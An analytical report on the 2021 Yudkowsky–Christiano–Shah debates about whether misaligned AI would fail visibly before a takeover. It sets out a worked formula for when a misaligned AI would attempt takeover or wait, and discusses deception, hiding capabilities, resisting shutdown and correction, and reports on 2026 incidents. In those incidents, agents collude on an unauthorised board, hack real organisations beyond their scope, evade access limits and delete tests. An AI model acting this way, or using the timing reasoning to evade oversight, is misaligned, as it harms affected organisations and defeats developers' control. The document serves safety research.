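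Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to spend 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. This clearly favours Christiano, although the total is not yet in the trillions and is not the research budget he described, since capital spending includes data centres that serve customers.

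Christiano also expected AI to automate AI research gradually, before the end of the world. Yudkowsky said that AI doing all of the research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world and "hence doesn't happen", though he did not want to be definite before he understood what Christiano meant. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, compared with under 1% in February. The company measured this itself, using its own models to make the ratings. If the figure is roughly right, it favours Christiano, because AI has taken over a large part of the work without the world ending. It does not contradict Yudkowsky, who was talking about AI doing all of the research, and the six-month rise was fast for a gradual change.

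World output has so far been the least useful measure for distinguishing the two views. Christiano thought a year of 10% growth before doom was very likely, but admitted that it might come too late to be useful. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve. He wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, and said that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the beginning of "Paul's Prophecy". Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could not win a bet on this until doom.

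In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a post from early 2022, Christiano offered a bet on economic growth. He gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of more than 10% growth before 2045, if the growth really came from automation. Yudkowsky would win if it became clear that the end was near too quickly for this to happen, for example if growth jumped from under 10% one year to 50% the next. Four years at 10% would raise output by 46%, so this test is much easier to meet than Christiano's usual one of a doubling in four years. Growth is still close to the 3–4% a year that he quoted in 2021, which favours neither view because both men expected ordinary growth at this stage.

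Yudkowsky pictured a 2031 with self-driving cars, a "super Codex" and romantic chatbots that had become a hundred-billion-dollar industry and a source of "(arguably justified) moral panic". He thought such chatbots would earn $1 billion a year before cars could drive themselves freely on ordinary roads. Christiano was willing to disagree about chatbots but had no detailed forecast for them. He thought machine translation was worth perhaps $100 million a year and predicted that it would grow more by doublings than by tenfold leaps.

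A commenter proposed a bet that at least a month would pass between the first car able to drive itself anywhere and the end of the world. Yudkowsky replied that he could infer very little from the arrival of such cars about how much time was left.

### No bet on accidents

These proposals all concern what AI can do, how widely people use it or what they pay for it. Neither man proposed a bet on accidents or smaller disasters, either in the chat of 14–15 September or in the comment exchange that produced their one recorded bet. The moral panic over chatbots comes closest to a forecast of visible harm, and Yudkowsky mentioned it as background. The commenter's bet on cars includes the end of the world but no smaller disaster.

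Christiano and Yudkowsky may have had nothing to bet on here. Yudkowsky had already said that a smaller event before a catastrophe would not surprise him, so he would have had little reason to bet against one. A useful bet would have needed a narrower question, such as whether, by 2025, developers would catch an AI deliberately deceiving them, or whether any government would halt a project because of such deception. Even if one of them were right about every question of revenue and investment, that would not show whether a dangerous AI will give any warning.

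### The Olympiad

The bet they did record came out of a discussion of theorem-proving programs in November 2021. Yudkowsky wrote that he "would not be surprised at all" by shocking headlines about such programs in 2023, followed in 2024 by an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual six-problem contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano put this at about 1%. He became less confident after looking at past contests, because four full solutions had been enough for gold more often than he remembered, and one year's problems could happen to suit a machine.

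*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the final terms. An AI built before the contest had to perform well enough for gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits. The forecasts did not require developers to release the program publicly, as an existing challenge did. Christiano gave the event an 8% chance. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a separate 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years, which his rule usually identified as problem 6.

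Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation but no money. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so a gold would double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, which is one "bit" of credit. Without a gold, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, since he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. One reader thought a doubling was far too strong for a question neither man had studied much. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's views much.

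On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems. The date comes from a comment under *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. According to the announcement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind also reached gold.

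In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the betting site Manifold, someone who was apparently Christiano said he would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough of the problems. One commenter under the 2022 post thought that OpenAI's first announcement did not yet count. According to a later comment there, the market resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming", so the terms were met and Yudkowsky won. Christiano won on the separate claim about the hardest problem, since OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems but not problem 6.

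The result's implications for takeoff are less clear. Christiano had written in advance that a gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he said in the same post that it would have little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. TheBayesian (2025), in *TheBayesian's Shortform*, thought DeepMind's gold warranted only a small update because the problems were unusually easy, but was surprised that an ordinary reasoning model had won it.

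The sequence of results seems to fit Christiano's view better than the date of the gold does. An OpenAI program had solved two Olympiad problems by early 2022, and DeepMind reached silver level in 2024, a year before the gold. By then, anyone following this one skill could foresee it. Yudkowsky had similarly predicted that sceptics could reliably rule out an achievement only about two years ahead, though many went on saying "not for another five or ten years" until then.

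### The last six months

Late on 14 September and into the next morning, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed what Yudkowsky could point to before a catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that in some sad scenarios there would be a little value in having Christiano declare him right six months beforehand. Christiano replied that he cared a lot about those six months, and that everything would probably be clearer by then regardless of their bets. He guessed that Yudkowsky was more pessimistic. Yudkowsky agreed that he was, "about other people's ability to notice what reality is screaming in their faces".

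This disagreement is much closer to the question of warnings than any of the bets, and it is mainly about how people would react. Christiano expected a period in which AI was visibly transforming research and investment, and thought observers would draw the obvious conclusion. Earlier that evening, Yudkowsky had said he imagined AI starting to feel crazy to the people working on it. Many of them would look around nervously and privately wonder whether he had been right, but nobody would be able to say so publicly, and each would go on thinking that he must be mistaken.

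## Would a misaligned system fail in the open before it could win?

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how people would react in the last six months, but both assumed there would be visible warning signs. An AI trying to keep its developers from correcting it has a reason to hide such signs. On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could therefore turn from quiet to hostile very abruptly, even if its abilities had grown smoothly.

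### Hiding 95% is not enough

He granted that an AI that can hide 95% of what its acts mean will come before one that can hide everything about them, though perhaps by only two hours. But he said the earlier AI would not start anything, because it wouldn't want to get caught. It "bides its time and hides its capabilities", while the AI that can hide everything "strikes".

The same reasoning applies to human crime. A bank clerk who can disguise 95 of every 100 forged entries will go to prison over the other five, so a sensible clerk forges nothing until he can disguise them all. The auditors see a clean record and then a large theft, even though the clerk may have been getting slightly better at forgery every week.

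The people running the AI may also have reasons to keep quiet. Yudkowsky imagined a company whose AI can design nanofactories, but not ones good enough to save the world. Its operators know that a demonstration would bring unwelcome attention, so they wait too. In another sketch, an AI at a laboratory has just rebuilt itself into something better at building AI. The staff seriously debate whether to alert "Holden", presumably Karnofsky, and decide not to. Both stories were illustrations, but if something similar happened, a few dozen employees could see an alarming development that nobody else would hear about.

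In *Deceptive Alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues had already described an AI that waits. They called the point when it stops cooperating "defection", and thought it likely whenever the AI believes its developers will no longer modify it for defecting. Such an AI might defect as soon as training ends, while thousands of customers are using it and it is still too weak to defeat anyone. Its developers could then withdraw it. This version of the idea leaves much more room for precursor failures than Yudkowsky's.

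### Problems that appear late

An AI may also show no sign of a problem because it doesn't have the problem yet. In June 2022, a few months after the last logs came out, Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a numbered list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He accepted that people can gather "all sorts of information" from systems too weak to kill them, but he expected many of the problems of superintelligence not to appear at safe levels of ability.

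His example was an AI that changes its outward behaviour to look more aligned and deceive its programmers. If nobody knows when this would first appear relative to the other problems, the natural guess is somewhere in the middle. About half of the problems would then first appear in systems that may already be deceiving the people who test them.

This is only a guess from ignorance, and it is awkward for anyone who hopes to see deception early. If deception is the fifth of twenty problems to appear, people get an early warning about deception, but fifteen more problems come after it.

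Another item on the list concerns an AI that could really kill and replace its programmers. Yudkowsky meant an AI that knows the relevant facts and thinks another month of waiting and growing is unlikely to change its preferred strategy. Researchers can give a weaker AI an imitation of this choice, but no AI faces the real one until it is strong enough to carry it out. Yudkowsky thought researchers might learn something by deliberately producing such problems early, but they would first have to foresee the problems and then hope that a solution to the imitation also worked on the real one.

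Holden Karnofsky (2022) made a similar point, which he called the King Lear problem, in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. Lear gives his kingdom to two daughters who flatter him, and learns only after giving up power how they treat him without it. Karnofsky worries that an AI may actually behave well while humans are in control and stop once it is in control, in which case there would be no earlier deception to detect.

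Yudkowsky's main evidence that problems can come late is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and for tens of thousands of years people's desires served that end reasonably well. Then technologies such as contraception came in a quick burst, and people used them to get what they wanted without having the descendants. He noted that the break came even later than the introduction of farming, which was itself about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year process. However, monks and nuns gave up having children many centuries before the contraceptive pill, so there were smaller departures before the large one, though an observer would have had to understand what they meant.

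### A formula for waiting

Yudkowsky did not put the concealment argument into numbers. The formula here is this report's own, as are the values in it. Suppose that a misaligned AI is choosing between trying to take control now and waiting. Let *p* be its chance of success, *W* the value it places on winning, *L* what it loses if people catch it, and *B* the value of waiting. On average, an attempt is worth *pW* − (1 − *p*)*L*, and the AI makes one when this is greater than *B*. Rearranging gives the condition:

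*p* > (*B* + *L*) / (*W* + *L*)

With *W* = 100, *L* = 10 and *B* = 40, the threshold is 50/110, or about 0.45. The AI acts only when its chance of success is above that, so at most 55% of first attempts fail where people can see them. If *B*, the value of waiting, is 90 instead, the threshold rises to 0.91 and at most 9% fail.

| Value of waiting (*B*) | The AI acts when *p* exceeds | Largest share of first attempts that can fail |
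|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 91% |
| 40 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 90 | 0.91 | 9% |

The last column gives upper limits. If a new version raises the AI's chance of success from 0.30 straight to 0.99, its first attempt will fail only 1% of the time.

The formula also reproduces the abrupt change in behaviour. If *p* rises by one percentage point a month, it takes almost six years to go from 0.20 to 0.90. If *B* is 90, nobody sees an attempt during those years, and the AI acts two months after *p* reaches 0.90.

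The value of waiting comes mostly from the chance to try later with better odds. Suppose a later attempt would succeed 95% of the time, which makes it worth 94.5 on the same scale. If there is a 10% chance that developers replace the AI before then, and it values being replaced at zero, waiting is worth about 85 and the threshold is 0.86. If the chance of replacement is 60%, waiting is worth about 38 and the threshold falls to 0.43. Developers who often replace their models therefore give a misaligned AI a reason to try early, when it will probably fail. Harsher consequences for a failed attempt raise the threshold. With *B* at 40, increasing *L* from 10 to 100 moves it from 0.45 to 0.70, so there would be fewer failures to learn from, and any attempts would be more likely to succeed.

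An AI that waits until it is nearly sure of winning may have to survive several rounds of replacement in a slow takeoff, but may need to wait only a few weeks in a fast one. Christiano seems to have become less confident of a slow takeoff. A commenter under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, who had just spoken to him, said that he now gave it a 40% chance by his own definition, down from about two in three in 2021.

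### If the AI misjudges its chances

The formula assumes that the AI knows its own chances, is patient, wants something it would get by winning later, and is the only one deciding. If any of these assumptions is wrong, visible failures become possible again.

An AI that puts its chance of success at 0.95 will act even at the highest threshold in the table. If its real chance is 0.30, it will fail 70% of the time. The first systems to act are also likely to be overconfident, because a system that underestimates its chances will hold off from acting.

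Christiano disputed this assumption more directly than the others did. He replied to "AGI Ruin" the same month, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. According to a reader's summary in the comments, he argued that AI systems may start behaving deceptively before they can do it well, which gives people some chances to learn. The reader also said Christiano thought that Yudkowsky's stories often involve an AI vastly smarter than it needs to be to kill everyone, when they ought to be about the first AI strong enough to try. That AI would have much less room for error, and probably a worse idea of its own chances.

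Christiano also expected developers to train AI to show its abilities. An AI that hides its abilities gets worse results in training, and training then changes it. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI will hide its abilities for long, but it doesn't apply to hiding its aims. An AI can do its best at every task its developers set and still conceal what it would do if nobody could stop it.

One of Yudkowsky's own stories includes a visible failure of this sort. On 6 November, Rohin Shah asked him for a concrete account of how an AI becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky described a system trained on video games, text, images, puzzles and tasks with robots. While the researchers are still debating whether to let it trade stocks, it starts "visibly talking at people and trying to manipulate them", and there is an enormous fuss. It has worked out that some of its problems involve the things that generate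 text, meaning humans, and its plans now include them. Yudkowsky compared this to learning how to deal with the Goombas, the simple enemies in *Super Mario Bros.*

This AI manipulates people because that helps with its task, without waiting for a better moment. It either doesn't realise that its operators will object or doesn't take that into account. Shah thought this would take longer to happen than Yudkowsky did, but he accepted that it would happen eventually. So they agreed that an AI could fail in the open, and then argued about whether its developers could do anything useful afterwards.

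### If it has no reason to wait

An AI that cares only about its score on today's task gains nothing by waiting, so *B* is zero. Winning is worth less to it than taking over the world would be, but it also has less to lose. With *W* = 10 and *L* = 1, it will break the rules whenever it has more than a 9% chance of getting away with it, so it cheats often and people often catch it.

Ngo doubted that intelligence would automatically bring long-range aims, since he thought humans got theirs from evolution. In an email on 6 November, he added that not every AGI would be able to destroy the world, noting that humans have general intelligence too. He was interested in what people could do with systems less general or less inclined to act than the dangerous ones.

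Shah disagreed with Yudkowsky about how such aims would arrive. He expected AI to start with shallow rules of thumb that gradually become deeper until they amount to planning. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change from a system with many rules of thumb to one that really plans. If Shah is right, there should be a period when AI can plan far enough ahead to break a rule for a purpose, but not far enough to foresee that somebody will find out. People would see many failures in that period, and the later ones should be better planned.

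People would get the least warning from an AI that learns to plan over years before it learns to act on its plans, because it would already have a reason to wait by the time it could do anything they might notice. Nobody in these exchanges gave strong evidence about which ability is more likely to come first.

### If there are many systems

Suppose 100 misaligned systems are waiting to act, and each has a 2% chance of misjudging its position and acting too soon. If their mistakes are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one reveals its misalignment this way. Waiting is also less attractive to a system when another AI with different aims might win first. Christiano imagined many firms running AI of similar strength, so he had less reason than Yudkowsky to consider one system on its own.

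The human example in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* fits this too. Karnofsky used the cyclist Lance Armstrong to show how hard it is to distinguish behaving well from appearing to. Armstrong seemed unusually clean while his sport was cracking down on drugs. He had a sophisticated operation for hiding his drug use, but other people knew about it, and several former teammates eventually gave evidence against him.

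Copies of one AI may differ from a cycling team, however, because having the same training may lead them all to judge the odds the same way. If so, 100 copies would give people little more chance of seeing a mistake than one would. Yudkowsky also argued in "AGI Ruin" that twenty superintelligences would probably cooperate with each other and not with humanity. His argument depends on AIs being able to reason reliably about each other's code, which is a lot to assume of the first systems that might try to take over.

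### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, and published a technical report in August.

METR, the testing organisation that Beth Barnes founded, published its own brief investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

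The agents' interest in the scorer suggests they were pursuing the evaluation. A patient AI with larger plans might also want to know how people judge it, so the finding doesn't rule out a longer aim. But attacking a well-known company during a test would be a terrible way to protect such a plan. The agents' behaviour fits an AI that cares about the test much better than one waiting to carry out a larger plan.

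The incident also makes it harder to treat an AI developer's systems as a single actor. Hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated worked together, but about 500 of the 1,200 did not join the attack. The failure was enormous, yet OpenAI didn't trace it to its own agents until four days after the victim disclosed it, so an AI doesn't have to hide very well if its developers aren't looking in the right place.

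On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations, which dated back to April, and that malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident, Reuters reported.

The simplest explanation of the first three is that the models were doing the hacking exercise they had been given, against targets that should have been out of reach. They didn't need a long-range aim to do that. It would be more worrying if a model had recognised that an organisation was real and carried on anyway, but even that would show a lack of restraint rather than that the model was waiting.

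The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, compared two OpenAI models in a simulation. The Next Web reported the results in September. With OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside the scope of the test, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

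If newer models were already learning to wait, visible overreach should have become rarer, but here it became more than four times as common. However, the institute counted completed attacks, so greater skill could explain some or all of the increase, even if newer models tried no more often than older ones. An AI that recognised the simulation would also have had little reason to hold back.

The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer, and linked this to the company's decision to pause some of its training. Later in September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.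 An AI might question another chatbot to get help with the problem it was working on, though the act alone doesn't prove that motive. Probing a government website could serve many purposes. As far as these reports show, none of the systems had held back until it was likely to win.

### What impatient systems can tell us

Yudkowsky claims that an AI will wait if it has long-range aims, understands its position and would have better odds later. Agents that attack a company to learn about a scorer either don't meet those conditions or badly misjudge their chances, so their behavior can't show how an AI that does meet them would act.

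People on both sides of the claim could have expected impatient AI to fail publicly in 2026, so those failures give neither side a reason to change its mind about whether a misaligned AI would wait. A year without incidents would also be hard to interpret, because neither a well-aligned AI nor a patient misaligned one would have caused trouble.

The incidents support Christiano's expectation that AI would misbehave before it could hide its misbehaviour well. They also count against the idea that the agents in the July attack had a secret plan to take over, since 700 of them gave themselves away over a test. Yudkowsky had said that a smaller event before a catastrophe would not surprise him, so the incidents don't refute him on this point, though they would refute anyone who had predicted no visible failures beforehand.

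In the appendices to her 2022 report, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Ajeya Cotra agreed that it would be extremely valuable to know what observation would be major evidence against her view, but she found it difficult to name one. Her main answer was that someone could show her a flaw in the argument. This will not satisfy people who think a claim about AI should be testable by studying AI systems.

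Researchers could test part of the claim about waiting by giving an AI a long-range aim and an apparent opportunity to misbehave, then varying how likely it seems that the AI will be caught. If the threshold formula is roughly right, the AI should misbehave when the risk seems low and stop almost completely when it seems high. If it is only following a bad habit, the risk should make little difference. The test works only while the AI believes the opportunity is real. Yudkowsky wrote in "AGI Ruin" that an AI with strategic awareness can deceive people about whether it has that awareness, so these experiments are likely to be most reliable on systems that are not yet very good at recognising a test.

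## Could developers who saw a warning sign fix its cause?

Catching an AI misbehaving in an experiment helps only if somebody knows what to change. In the story Yudkowsky told Shah on 6 November 2021, the AI gives itself away early by trying to manipulate people. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the two then discussed what its developers could do next.

### A warning that everybody notices

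The AI in the story is a scaled-up relative of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Yudkowsky said that after the "enormous fuss" over the AI's manipulation, he could continue the story realistically, with everybody dying quickly, or have humanity die "with an unrealistic amount of dignity", and he chose the second.

Shah asked what had caused the manipulation. Yudkowsky answered that games had pushed the AI's planning over a threshold, and that hundreds of terabytes of web text had given it an implicit understanding of the people who wrote it. Alternatively, he said, somebody might have trained it to write code alongside programmers, which would have given it some practice at influencing them. Nobody set out to teach it manipulation in either case.

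Shah could see how this would end in catastrophe if such an early sign didn't worry the programmers. He called their reaction "potentially cruxy" for the probability of doom, meaning that changing his mind about it might change his estimate. But he said it didn't feel like "the main action".

Yudkowsky's scenario allowed for careful programmers. He expected at least one person at DeepMind to have read his work, and he was willing to suppose that Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, understood how deadly the situation was. The staff would recognize the warning sign but be unable to fix its cause, while AGI became easier for other people to build.

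Shah guessed that Yudkowsky was thinking of social pressures and of patches that make a system look fixed. Yudkowsky replied that the problem was "the unavailability of any actual fix". He said that even a company that knew such patches were lethal could only wait for somebody else to destroy the world. Shah agreed that the world would be in trouble if alignment were as hard as Yudkowsky believed and nobody had already arranged to stop the race.

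Yudkowsky's own scenario therefore includes a visible precursor failure that people survive and developers take seriously, and that has the same cause as the later catastrophe. To answer him, an optimist has to show both that such failures are likely and that somebody could fix the cause before a competitor builds something worse.

In the discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano, a weak AI delights its operators by avoiding some of what they object to. This warning is less helpful, and the operators are in a worse position than the DeepMind staff, because they will probably reward the AI for hiding the problem. In the version with "unrealistic amounts of dignity", the operators recognise the danger, back off and try to align the AI, but fail. Then they or somebody else carries on regardless.

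### What would count as a fix

A patch stops bad behaviour in the situations that developers check, while a fix removes the cause and so also stops the behaviour where nobody is checking. Suppose the developers in Yudkowsky's story penalise every manipulative message they recognise. The AI might learn not to manipulate people, or just not to send messages that its developers recognise as manipulative. In both cases, concern fades and the test results look excellent.

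Shah asked whether the underlying problem was that developers had trained the AI on a task that wasn't what they really wanted. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one way to describe one of several fundamental problems. The only remedy he knew was to train the AI to do something too small to stop anyone else from ending the world.

He argued that ordinary correction would not work for the most capable systems. Developers can't ask an AGI to build a billion nanosystems, label the ones that wiped out humanity as bad, and train it on the labels, because the first lethal one would leave nobody to do the labelling. Even if they survived, training by reward works only if some attempts are good and people can tell those from the bad ones.

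Earlier that day, Shah had suggested ways fairly narrow AI could help. One assistant could examine another neural network and give its parts names that humans understand, or perhaps even rewrite the whole network as a readable computer program. Another could search for inputs that make the network misbehave. Yudkowsky said that better transparency would give people stronger evidence that their systems were planning to kill them, but no way to make the systems stop. Shah answered that developers could change a system by training it on the bad inputs the search found.

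Yudkowsky had plenty of such ideas himself. He thought the usual success rate was 5%. At that rate, testing sixty would produce three that worked, and he didn't expect that to be enough.

His claim about transparency seems too strong. Developers who can see whether an AI is planning to deceive them can try several training methods and keep one that makes the plan disappear. That is much better than judging by behaviour alone, though how much better depends on how often the training works. Suppose a tool catches 95% of hidden plans and never raises a false alarm, and developers use only the systems that pass.

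| Systems with a hidden plan, out of 100 | Bad systems that pass | Good systems that pass | Share of passing systems that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 90 | 0.6% |
| 90 | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |

The same tool is very reassuring if alignment usually works, but it gives almost no reason to trust a system with the world if alignment usually fails. Shah made a similar point in his summary the next morning. He thought this sort of help would significantly reduce the risk, while he understood Yudkowsky to think people would still need a miracle. Their disagreement seemed to be about how hard alignment is.

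On 13 November, Yudkowsky described an experiment that might, with luck, show the difference between a patch and a fix. Redwood Research, a small AI safety laboratory, was trying to teach a model to recognise when text from GPT-3 was non-violent. If the researchers then gave the model a different enough kind of text, they might see what it had learned instead of "nonviolence", or at least a tenth of what it had learned.

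AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) describes a project like this, in which a user draws samples from a text generator until a classifier accepts one as safe. Ziegler explained that his team had not retrained the generator. The classifier is therefore a patch, since the generator is as likely as before to write something bad. The combined system could still be a very good product, as long as the classifier rarely makes a mistake and nothing is trying to get past it.

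### From safe tasks to dangerous ones

Shah asked why developers couldn't simply train an AI, across a wide range of situations, to do what a human would call the right thing. When Yudkowsky asked for an example, Shah imagined an AI that answers emails and tweets while users say whether the replies are good. He assumed it was not yet clever enough to manipulate the users through its replies. He said he couldn't prove this scenario was unsafe but didn't strongly believe it was safe either, and he wasn't recommending it as a plan.

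Yudkowsky objected that this training happens only where the AI is too weak to do damage or fool the people rating it, and that preventing anyone else from destroying the world would require a far more powerful AI in very different situations. Those situations would differ from the safe examples in ways the examples never differed from each other. An AI that answers email never gets a real choice between obeying its developers and taking permanent control from them, so no user ever rates how it chooses.

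Yudkowsky had told Ngo that an AI trained to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones. Shah used this comparison to ask why good conduct shouldn't carry over as easily as skill. Yudkowsky agreed that things can carry over a long way, as human abilities did "from the savannah to the vacuum". He expected the AI's ability to carry over, but he expected its corrigibility, the property that lets developers correct it, to fail.

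Nate Soares gave the clearest reason the following day. He argued that ways of thinking that work in many fields help with almost every problem an AI is trained on, so the AI learns them repeatedly. The values people want it to pursue are not built into those problems and have no simple boundary. Shah replied that a lot of human values are implicit in the internet text that AI learns to predict, and that training on human feedback isn't so far removed from values.

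Shah's reply is a good answer to the idea that training contains hardly any information about what people want. It is weaker on motives, because an AI can understand human values well and use that understanding to pursue other goals.

Corrigibility is also difficult because an AI usually achieves less of what it wants if somebody shuts it down, so nearly any goal gives it a reason to resist. MIRI had looked for a way to describe an AI that would allow a shutdown without trying to cause one. Soares said MIRI had hoped to show that the conflict between pursuing a goal and allowing a shutdown was superficial, but had failed.

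In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argued that this failure was weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable, because society had spent very little effort on the problem and MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve. He also thought animal breeding was a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because breeders choose what to select for. He expected that humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility would probably still be friendly across the range of behaviour humans show today, though the method might break down far beyond human ability.

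The evidence from a correction that succeeds is also ambiguous. Soares listed three reasons why a young, weak AI might accept one:

- It is corrigible.
- It is pursuing what is good, and the correction helps.
- It wants something else, and calculates that accepting is better for its goals than risking a shutdown.

All three kinds of AI look alike while they are weak. The third kind will stop accepting corrections once it can safely refuse them, and the developers could not have told from its record that it was different.

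Shah thought that training an AI on safe tasks gives "no particular reason for it to be safe", but no huge reason for it to be unsafe either. He would not have been greatly shocked if the AI had learned the right thing from those tasks alone. His view seems to fit the evidence of the time better than Yudkowsky's confidence did, because Yudkowsky had an argument for how good behaviour could fail to carry over but no measurement of how often it would.

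Yudkowsky didn't have a worked example either. On 13 November, Shah asked which wrong goal the MuZero-like system would end up with. Yudkowsky said it would be hard to guess in advance, just as nobody could have worked out what humans would be like from knowing that natural selection favours offspring. He offered to make up some "weird false specifics", but Shah thought they probably wouldn't change his mind, and the system's goal was left unspecified.

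Shah's uncertainty is still a problem for the developers, because if they can't tell whether a correction will keep working in a more powerful system, they can't tell whether the warning helped them.

### Learning before the first critical try

On 7 November, Yudkowsky compared optimists about alignment to people with a first start-up or a first rocket, who normally begin with high hopes, fail, and become more realistic. He thought the optimists couldn't learn this way with AGI because the failure would kill everyone. Shah offered to bet on whether alignment researchers would grow more pessimistic as their ideas failed, but withdrew the offer when he realised that the failure Yudkowsky had in mind was a superintelligence killing everybody.

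Shah then separated two claims that he thought the phrase "first try" might combine. He accepted the first, that people die if the first superintelligence they can't control is misaligned. He mostly disagreed with the second, that people learn "approximately nothing" about that situation from working on systems they can control. He suggested that if Yudkowsky and Soares believed the second claim, it would explain much of their confidence in doom.

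He could see three arguments for the second claim. Weaker systems might respond well to an alignment method because they lack whatever makes general intelligence dangerous. They might already be misaligned but behaving well to survive. Or a fast takeoff might leave very little time to study the last safe systems. Only the second argument involves deception, so even a completely honest system could badly mislead developers.

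Yudkowsky accepted that early failures can teach developers something. His example was the Dartmouth project of the mid-1950s, whose members hoped to make large advances towards artificial intelligence in one summer. Their failure showed them that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but "it didn't show them the correct way to build AGI in 1957 instead".

The example is a fair warning that a single failure may teach little, but a misaligned AI gives researchers more to work with than the Dartmouth group had. Researchers can copy the AI, run it again with one thing changed, and see whether the failure comes back. They may still be puzzled after a thousand runs, but they will know much more about the failure than that it happened.

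In June 2022, Christiano made nearly the same distinction as Shah. He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first use of an AI strong enough that they couldn't survive a mistake. He rejected the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures, and accused Yudkowsky of often moving between the two claims. The accusation is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who had given the Dartmouth answer. They actually disagree about how much of what people learn from weak systems will still be true of strong ones.

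Christiano thought researchers could work on alignment much as scientists work on other problems, because they already had toy models of alignment failures, standards for understanding networks that they couldn't yet meet, and theoretical questions they couldn't yet answer. He wrote that alignment differs from other problems in that "reality doesn't force us to solve the problem", so people can build AGI without having solved it. He thought this made the problem vastly harder for institutions but not for science.

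He also answered the argument that many problems will appear only after AI has begun to deceive its programmers. He said people can study that kind of deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they die, but otherwise they can go on to study the other problems.

This works if developers can tell whether they have solved a problem. If they have only taught the AI to deceive them in ways they don't detect, they will study the later problems with false data and believe they are making progress. Yudkowsky raised a similar worry in an older exchange with Christiano on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. Christiano hoped to turn nearly all alignment problems into ordinary machine learning problems, and Yudkowsky was nervous about whether anything could test their disagreement before the "mission-critical stage".

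### Many small steps

Yudkowsky imagined developers aligning a weak system and then relying on the result in an enormously stronger one. Christiano's other main reply was that he saw nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI that would require such a large jump. He thought developers could keep training the AI as its intelligence gradually increased. They could also have it practise many smaller tasks with quick feedback and combine those skills in large projects, at first alongside many humans.

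*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* makes this argument with actual models. OpenAI needs alignment methods that carry over from roughly GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then to GPT-5.5, and so on at an increasing pace, but it doesn't need the methods it used on GPT-3 to work on GPT-5.4. A commenter agreed that this describes current models but doubted that the approach would keep working. If developers keep making an opponent more intelligent, and have to hope it makes no drastic move before they update their defences, a small increase in its intelligence may be enough for it to get past them.

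Whether small steps help depends on how many failures developers notice along the way. Suppose, for illustration, that developers build ten new models in a row, each with a 5% chance that alignment fails to carry over.

| Failures that developers notice and truly repair | Chance that alignment survives all ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Half | 78% |
| Nine in ten | 95% |

Small steps make a big difference if most failures can be seen and fixed, but otherwise they only spread the danger over more steps. The table also assumes that developers are as good at noticing a failure in the tenth model as in the first. Another commenter thought this was already becoming doubtful. In their view, Anthropic's methods for detecting coherent misalignment in its models depend heavily on the models being unable to hide it, and the models are getting better.

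Some everyday evidence suggests that developers can change more than appearances. One commenter pointed out that coding models used to delete a program's tests fairly often, so that no test could fail, and that newer models do this less. The commenter took this as a sign that developers can make a model optimize more for the real result than for the report it sees. They admitted that developers might only be switching which kind of report the model optimizes for, but saw no reason to think so.

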